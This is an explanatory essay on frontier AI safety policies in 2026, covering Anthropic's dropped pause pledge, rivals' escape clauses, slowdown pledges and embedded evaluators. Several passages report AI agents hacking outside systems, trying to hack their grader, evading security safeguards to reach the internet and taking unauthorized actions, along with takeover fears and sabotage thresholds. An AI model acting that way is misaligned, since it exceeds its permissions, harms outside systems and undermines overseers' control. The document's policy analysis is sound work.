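Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European code of practice agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Mistral signed it, although it had published no framework under the Seoul commitments. Meta refused to sign. Signatories still choose their own definition of acceptable risk, so a lenient company can keep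 the promise more easily than a strict one. But they must define at least one level of risk that the model hasn't reached, and submit reports that the EU's AI Office can question.

SB 53 requires developers to regularly send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, even if those models are unreleased. Most companies had not done this voluntarily. Williams and Freund praise Anthropic for covering internal models in its new public risk reports, and write that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

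SB 53 also changes the consequences of breaking a promise. Before 2026, a US lab that ignored its own framework risked bad publicity. Now it can also be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a frontier developer, though the embarrassment of a public case could hurt it more. The law raises safety standards mainly at companies that would otherwise have published nothing or ignored what they wrote. It does less to encourage stronger commitments, because a company that promises more can be penalized for breaking more promises, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the document vague.

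The two labs that published first now keep separate documents for legal purposes: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's scaling policy remains voluntary. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, but lets the company decide how much to promise in it. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from removing its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

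## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training a model if the required safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, mainly because it did not expect other developers to stop too. For more than a year, one lab after another had been giving itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival was less careful.

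### How rivals' conduct entered the safety policies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not mention competitors' safeguards in their first frameworks, and Anthropic allowed for them only in an extreme emergency. Within about six months, all three had written broader clauses. The table follows the account by Williams and colleagues.

| Date | Company | When it might do less | Conditions or later changes |
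|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google removed this line in September 2025, but may still relax security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
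| April 2025 | OpenAI | A rival releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the risk, announce it, and stay stricter than the rival |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also judge a model partly by what it adds to tools people can already get, which may include rivals' models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but under its clause would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released one.

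Anthropic wrote its escape clause first, so Google and OpenAI may have copied it, as they had copied the format of Anthropic's policy. But METR had suggested this kind of clause in 2023, and all three labs faced the same competition, so Google and OpenAI could have added theirs independently. OpenAI also attached stricter conditions to its clause than Anthropic did, which it would not have needed to do if it only wanted an excuse.

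The clauses rest on the idea that one lab's safeguards achieve little once a rival offers the same dangerous ability without them. Williams and colleagues point out that this is true of deliberate misuse only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. The idea is less plausible for accidents. If a model gives harmful medical advice, the damage grows with the number of people using it, so a second careless company adds to the damage. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor has had more fatal crashes.

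Anthropic had also loosened a promise that had nothing to do with rivals. In 2023 it promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before training models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. This was meant to settle the rules before a valuable model depended on them. On March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise because, according to its changelog, dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. It promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

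Less than two months later, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger ASL-3 protections. A post from that week, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of retreating from its promises. Anthropic had changed the rule before it activated ASL-3, so it did not break the policy then in force. But the old rule would have applied for the first time then, and because Anthropic could remove it shortly beforehand, the rule had not bound the company very tightly.

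### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Many safeguards it once promised unilaterally are now only recommendations for the industry. The table summarizes the policy's four danger thresholds.

| What the model could do | What Anthropic will do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every developer |
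|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers and security controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams can't use the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by governments |
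| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Publish its assessment of the model's abilities and the risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not commit such sabotage |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical development work, and test models for dangerous behaviour | Make a strong argument that neither foreign states, nor the developer's own staff, nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

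The recommendations are demanding. At the last threshold, for example, a developer should be able to show that even its own chief executive could not misuse the model.

Anthropic still promises the ASL-3 security protections it already has, but Williams and Freund note that a higher standard now appears only among the policy's recommendations. That standard, Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, would protect a model's weights from theft by governments. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead, removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, and deleted its references to hacking.

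The policy adds two kinds of public document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving safeguards. One goal is to develop a way of attacking Anthropic's safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. The company grades its own progress and calls the goals public targets, not hard commitments. It promises to try not to weaken goals simply because it is failing to meet them.

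The second is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic justifies the danger partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If it relies heavily on this argument, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

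Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. In other cases, Anthropic can decide whether to invite reviewers, although it said it was already running trials of outside review.

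### When Anthropic still has to delay a model

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the pause commitment. It requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, this means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

Anthropic must delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. In that case, it must match their safety before going ahead.

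Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in January, its nearest rival is six months behind, and Anthropic needs eight months to make its safety argument. The policy does not define "soon", so suppose it means within three months. Anthropic has to hold the model back until April, when the rival is three months away and the obligation ends. It can then go ahead with five months of safety work unfinished. Under the 2023 policy, it would have waited until September, two months after the rival finished its model.

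If Anthropic led by only two months, it would not have to delay at all. Frontier developers rarely have long leads, so this clause may never require more than a short delay.

Suppose Anthropic, Lab B and Lab C all have highly capable models. B can show that its model is safe, but C cannot. Anthropic does not have to delay, even if its own safeguards are much worse than B's, because it isn't in the lead and one of its competitors is careless. If C improves its safeguards and can prove it, Anthropic must delay until its own are as good as B's and C's. But if C is careful and keeps its methods secret, Anthropic does not have to delay, because it lacks the required evidence of C's care.

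A third clause covers individual safeguards. If B has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay a model in the meantime.

Appendix A is therefore a conditional pledge, with the weakness that race models predict. If every lab adopted it, they could all stay careless, because no lab would have to take precautions before the others, except under the clause for a lab in the lead.

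The appendix also leaves out some serious dangers. A model that helped terrorists design a new pathogen would not trigger a mandatory delay unless it also sped up AI research enough to count as highly capable.

### What changed up to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Main changes |
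|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research, and adds that Anthropic may pause in other situations too |
| 3.2, April 29 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews, and requires its approval of the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 26 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4, July 8 | Narrows the research threshold, gives complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, and requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed information |

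In version 3.1, Anthropic responded to the complaint that it would now go ahead whatever the danger, writing that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that Appendix A does not cover. This is a statement of intent and adds no obligation, and Anthropic described the version's changes as mostly clarifications. Version 3.2 limited the company's discretion more, because the trust can now demand a review that executives might prefer to avoid.

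The research threshold matters most for the pause because it determines which models count as highly capable. Before 2026, a model crossed the first research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. A model crosses the current threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also crosses it if automation is a plausible reason.

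Anthropic explains what it means by doubling progress with the example of a year in which changes in training budgets and methods together would normally make models nine times as powerful. Twice as much progress would make them 81 times as powerful. But suppose a chip shortage would have limited the year's improvement to threefold, and AI systems doing research brought it back to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the speed of research compared with what it would have been, but this would not cross the threshold under version 3.4 because overall progress would be no faster than usual.

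Anthropic argues that the trend would then probably continue instead of accelerating, and the threshold is meant to catch AI that rapidly improves itself. That aim is reasonable, but a lab in this position would already depend on AI for much of its research, and Appendix A would not require it to slow down.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It wrote that if a careful lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

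Anthropic acknowledged that no such situation had yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, the company gave further reasons for acting before one arose. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. For example, Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of how much its models helped with biological work, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

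The higher safety levels also looked unattainable for a company acting alone. RAND's top level of security is meant to stop the most capable governments. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and thinks a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined its future levels so leniently that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

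Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. A lab may be more honest about a danger if admitting it doesn't mean having to stop. This is a good argument for Risk Reports, though Anthropic still has commercial reasons to play down its models' risks.

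The argument about rivals is a weaker reason for the February change because the old policy already had an exemption if a less careful lab caught up. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and need a reason to weaken them, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

They see three choices that Anthropic had: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exemption when the time came, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, because using the exemption would have tempted the company to claim that its own contribution to the danger was small. But if Anthropic had waited, it would have had to explain publicly which rival was being reckless and why its own model was now unsafe. That explanation might have helped a government decide whether to step in.

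### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people had understood the policy as a firm commitment. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, who said the pledge meant that if Anthropic believed its models' abilities exceeded its control over them, "they would stop building them."

Some critics recall Anthropic employees repeatedly telling them that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his crew bind him and ordered them not to untie him, so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. But Anthropic's board could change the policy whenever it chose. According to Semafor, a board member used the same image to explain the change, writing that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

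Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, called the unilateral commitments "implied". They agree that the exemption had made every commitment conditional in principle, but add that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. That criticism seems fair. Anthropic benefited for more than two years from the belief that its promise was binding, because the promise to pause was the main difference between its policy and ordinary safety procedures.

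Critics also object that any lab could use Anthropic's reasoning. If three labs each argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing, all three continue, and each can truthfully say that the other two are continuing. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of argument to that of a mine owner whose employee developed cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. No single owner could have prevented the illness, but courts in some countries would still hold all five liable.

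Appendix A partly answers this objection, since Anthropic would have to be careful if everyone else were, but it does nothing to get the others started. Williams and Freund concluded that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, and they thought its efforts so far fell short of what its own argument implied. By November, Amodei was calling for a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a law would resemble the promise Anthropic had given up nine months earlier, but would apply to all developers.

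A third criticism is that the change could weaken trust in future pledges. In the assurance game described earlier, a rival whose confidence in Anthropic's promises fell from 70% to 40% would switch from caution to speed. Karnofsky and his colleagues could reply that a promise nobody expected the company to keep was worth little anyway. Williams and Freund had themselves thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is honestly correcting a promise or escaping one that has become hard to keep, so the change could reduce their trust in either case.

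Competition between labs explains the removal of the pause commitment much better than the government's threat against Anthropic does. The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to punish Anthropic for limiting military use of Claude, which made it easier to suspect a connection. But the scaling policy does not cover either of the disputed uses, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands two days later.

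### Did the safety ceiling fall?

The safety ceiling depends on what developers do, so a weaker promise doesn't automatically lower it. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, including its classifiers, access controls and ASL-3 security. It had weakened only its commitment to stronger measures in the future.

Anthropic also later went further than the new policy required. Six weeks after the change, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking skills, a danger the policy no longer mentioned. On November 30 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay reported that Amodei described the delay as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and said it was not a response to any specific incident.

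These two delays show that a company can be cautious without a promise, and they count against the claim that Anthropic dropped its pledge so that it could stop being careful. But Anthropic decided when each delay began and what would end it, and it could have decided against either without breaking its policy. The 2023 version of the policy would at least have given employees and reporters a rule to hold the company to.

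The harder case would be a model that Anthropic considers dangerous and can't make safe in time, which would have required a pause under the old policy. Williams and Freund think the company is now more likely to release such a model. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action. They doubt that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable danger and justifies going ahead would provoke the same reaction. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

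The strictest written promise got weaker. In December 2025, METR credited six companies, including Anthropic, with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Anthropic would now qualify mainly through Appendix A. Microsoft's promise to pause is more direct than anything left in Anthropic's policy.

### What rivals did afterwards

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly those about pausing.

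Google, by contrast, strengthened its framework, publishing version 3.1 on April 17, less than two months after Anthropic's change. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a team member at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the update a meaningful improvement. Google had previously concentrated on abilities that could lead to severe harm, and it added earlier thresholds for significant harm. One covers models that might be stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control.

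Google also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. The new measures include background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams that look for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, so on this point Google now promises more than Anthropic. If Anthropic could match these measures at similar cost, Appendix A would oblige it to make a significant effort to do so. A race to the top should work this way, though here Google would be leading and Anthropic following.

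Google was probably not responding to Anthropic's change. Google did not issue a press release, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) attributes its approach to "the broader conversation" about such frameworks. New laws in California and Europe gave Google another reason to improve the document, and Anthropic had announced Mythos ten days earlier. Google did not adopt anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. The reviewer suggested that Google should, and criticized it for saying so little about who can block a release or when outsiders would examine its decisions.

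OpenAI neither loosened nor tightened its main policy that spring. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI already had a clause about less careful rivals, so it had little need to copy Anthropic's. It adopted stricter internal rules in the autumn, after incidents involving its own models.

In the nine months after Anthropic's decision, its two closest rivals did not follow it in weakening their commitments, and neither cited that decision as a reason for its own changes. That is a short time, though, and the fear was mainly about what labs would do when a pause became expensive. A lab can also keep the wording of its promise but interpret it more leniently, as critics accused OpenAI of doing. Anthropic's decision may have its main effect the next time a rival has to choose between keeping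 a safeguard and releasing a model on schedule.

### The cost to Anthropic's reputation

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce the dangers of AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments, and the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By November 24, the center had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

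The statement singled out Anthropic, although other labs had never promised as much and some had weaker policies. A lab that makes a strong promise and withdraws it may draw more criticism than one that never made it, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. But if withdrawing a promise did a lab no damage, people would have little reason to believe such promises.

Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares began trading the day after the statement, following an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares also rose when the company announced its training delay on November 30. The damage is more likely to appear in recruitment, since Nolan describes the critics as a community Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. If recruits start to doubt Anthropic's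 promises, its rivals will feel less pressure to match them.

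## The slowdown pledges of September to December 2026

Anthropic's current policy requires it to delay a model only in rare circumstances, so almost any other slowdown requires a new decision. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic twice decided to hold back training, and so did OpenAI. In between, the leaders of four of the biggest US labs endorsed a slower pace. Rivals had previously copied documents and release policies. Giving up training time is harder to copy, and these months offer some evidence of how rivals respond when a lab does it.

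### The first pauses

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a joint statement about competitive pressure in AI development, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. That was more than the nearly 900 who had backed Anthropic against the Pentagon in the spring. In an assurance game, such a statement could help by itself, because an executive who fears that rivals will race can see that many of the rivals' employees would rather not race.

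The labs soon had a more immediate reason to slow down. Their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked outside computer systems during training and testing. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic had reported two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

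During this pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Such criteria are a better way to end a pause than a date set in advance, because they require the team to finish something first.

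Anthropic may not have paused in response to OpenAI. OpenAI announced its pause first, but Anthropic's had already lasted several weeks when the company disclosed it, so it may have begun before OpenAI's announcement. Both labs had just had the same kind of accident, which is enough to explain both pauses.

### Nine hours on September 12

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet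 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling later models from ones too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. By late 2026, he considered models a "gold mine" for such research. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time to improve alignment (getting models to act as people intend).

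He proposed three steps. Labs would first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The essay called for a slowdown but did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone.

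Berkowitz (2026) described the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted the essay and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was right but that "the details need working through".

Musk's reply is the most surprising of these, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman had already been moving toward one. In an interview the day before the essay appeared, he said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined it.

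All of them also faced the same political pressure. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to pass something on AI before they left Washington, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Chemical companies had a similar motive for promising to run cleaner plants. Agreeing with an essay also required no sacrifice, and neither Musk nor Hassabis named a model he would delay.

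### The challenge from David Sacks

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, responded late that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to limit the pace of frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies asking for them.

This is a reasonable test of sincerity, since a lab that slows down alone can't be doing it to burden its rivals. But a sincere lab could still fail the test, because in an assurance game a lab may want everyone to slow down and not want to go first. Amodei had indicated this by making speed limits part of the step that requires coordination.

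By October, critics within the AI safety movement were making a related charge, that Anthropic's actions seemed hard to reconcile with its stated aims. Mowshowitz recounts that one of them, Nathan Calvin, listed examples from the past year. The company had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, started a team to design its own chips, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Claude now led 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions that predated his call for pacing.

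That reply is partly fair, because Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time for safety work, not as halting progress. But rivals can see Anthropic's purchases as well as its essays, and a company that buys that much computing power clearly intends to stay at the frontier. Calvin also cited Anthropic's comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. If every lab believed the comment, none would accept a slowdown that might make it lose first place.

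### OpenAI's pause from September 20 to October 1

Eight days after the essay, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It did so because a research model had got around security safeguards and gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules it adopted afterwards:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether they could get out.
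- A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Developers have to write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.
- OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

OpenAI had in effect done what Sacks asked, since it stopped without waiting for the government. But the incident explains the timing much better than Sacks's dare or Amodei's essay. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, before either of them wrote.

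The essay may still have made the pause easier. If OpenAI's leaders believed that Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI were serious about a slower pace, they had less reason to fear losing ground. They do not seem to have felt very reassured. Constantin reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in their November statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued for shared rules so that cautious labs aren't left behind. OpenAI had paused alone, and no agreement obliged any other lab to stop after a similar accident.

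The pause did not extend to OpenAI's products. On September 29, while training was still on hold, the company presented many new ones at its developer conference, including a personal assistant that can act more independently, Basu reported. During Altman's speech, The New York Times published a report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the accidents influenced the company more than its own staff's warnings did.

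The new rules probably matter more than the 11 days. Training without internet access makes some research slower or harder for as long as the rule lasts, and a rival can copy the rule without an agreement. But outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI is following it, and the company is free to drop it.

### Embedded evaluators as a test of imitation

Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators is a better test than the pauses of whether one developer can influence others, because the commitment did not follow automatically from an accident. It is also specific enough for other developers to copy or refuse.

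Anthropic began carrying out the promise within five weeks. On October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working with Anthropic as evaluators, and it was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR sent six people, who received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but has no veto over the conclusions, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

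The case for letting evaluators work inside a lab is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. That is too late to catch a model that causes harm during internal use or sabotages the training of its successor. Testing only the finished model also reveals little about a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. The OpenAI agents' attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea, but its point about timing holds regardless.

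Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't act as a check on Anthropic, because it has too few people, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where someone who had lived with or dated the people under review would normally have to step aside. Anthropic's criteria for independence cover financial ties, such as owning shares in the company, and would not exclude a close friend.

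Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that this comparison overstates METR's power, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor and a bank regulator can order changes. The six evaluators can only report what they see. Their reports still have some value if they are willing to publish criticism, and Mowshowitz noted in October that METR had questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's Risk Reports while agreeing that the risk was low.

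Within a day, OpenAI promised to match the commitment. To do so in practice, it would have to name its evaluators, let them see training as well as finished models, and allow them to publish what they find. Such a promise is easy to make. Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews before it offered evaluators desks.

The other sign of imitation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed 17 days after the essay. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls. An independent board committee should oversee all of this and make sure that the company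 fixes any problems.

Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's. The steps are similar, but the accord requires less. Occasional visits by an outside auditor could probably satisfy it, even if the auditor had no employee-like access or right to publish. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

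It is also doubtful that the accord came from Anthropic's example. It includes a promise to prevent models from hacking systems in unintended ways, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents of that kind. Banks and other large companies already have internal controls, internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee, so the accord's whole structure could have come from ordinary corporate practice. Anthropic's September pledge may still have made it harder to omit outside evaluators.

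The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported. By November Amodei wanted a law requiring every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, presumably because he did not think Anthropic's example and the accord were enough.

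### Anthropic's measures of November 30

Amodei announced in the second of his pacing essays that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and improve its alignment. Nolan reported that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco reported that it is also holding new advanced models back from general release.

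Over the previous months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The engineers it reassigned in the summer could return once their teams met the security criteria, but the first of these later moves are indefinite. They are a more lasting sacrifice because a lab can restart a delayed training run more easily than it can rebuild the team.

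Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He sees this as a way to prevent models from building their successors faster than people can follow.

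| When in 2026 | Lab | What it held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Agents had attacked outside systems |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained internet access |
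| From November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

The November delay is the only one of the four that did not follow an accident. Rumours that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption might have provided another motive. Nolan reports that the company has not confirmed them and that some experts thought them overblown. If Amodei's account is right, the delay is the clearest case so far of a lab slowing its training as a precaution, and it answers Sacks's challenge better than OpenAI's pause did. It also came 11 weeks after the challenge, just after more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

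### How much time the measures buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long each measure would delay dangerous AI, based on a model of how AI speeds up AI research. The milestones include AI that fully automates AI research, performing as well as the best human researchers, and, later, AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians with large uncertainty.

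| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work | The wait applies throughout the period of rapid AI progress |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work | The wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model |

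By this estimate, every two or three weeks of delay to the pretraining run slows Anthropic down by only about one day, because it can still improve its existing models, test new methods and prepare a better run in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimate also covers only the late start. Anthropic could slow down further if the people who would have improved the next model are now working on security.

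The shorter wait achieves more because Anthropic would repeat it with each new model. Suppose the current model makes research three times as fast as people could alone, and a new one makes it four times as fast. During a 14-day wait the lab still has the old model, so it does 42 days' worth of human research instead of 56. It then needs 3.5 days with the new model to make up the missing 14 days' worth. After four models with the same relative improvement, the lab would be two weeks behind where it would have been without the waits. If each model instead made research twice as fast as the last one did, every wait would set the lab back by seven days instead of 3.5.

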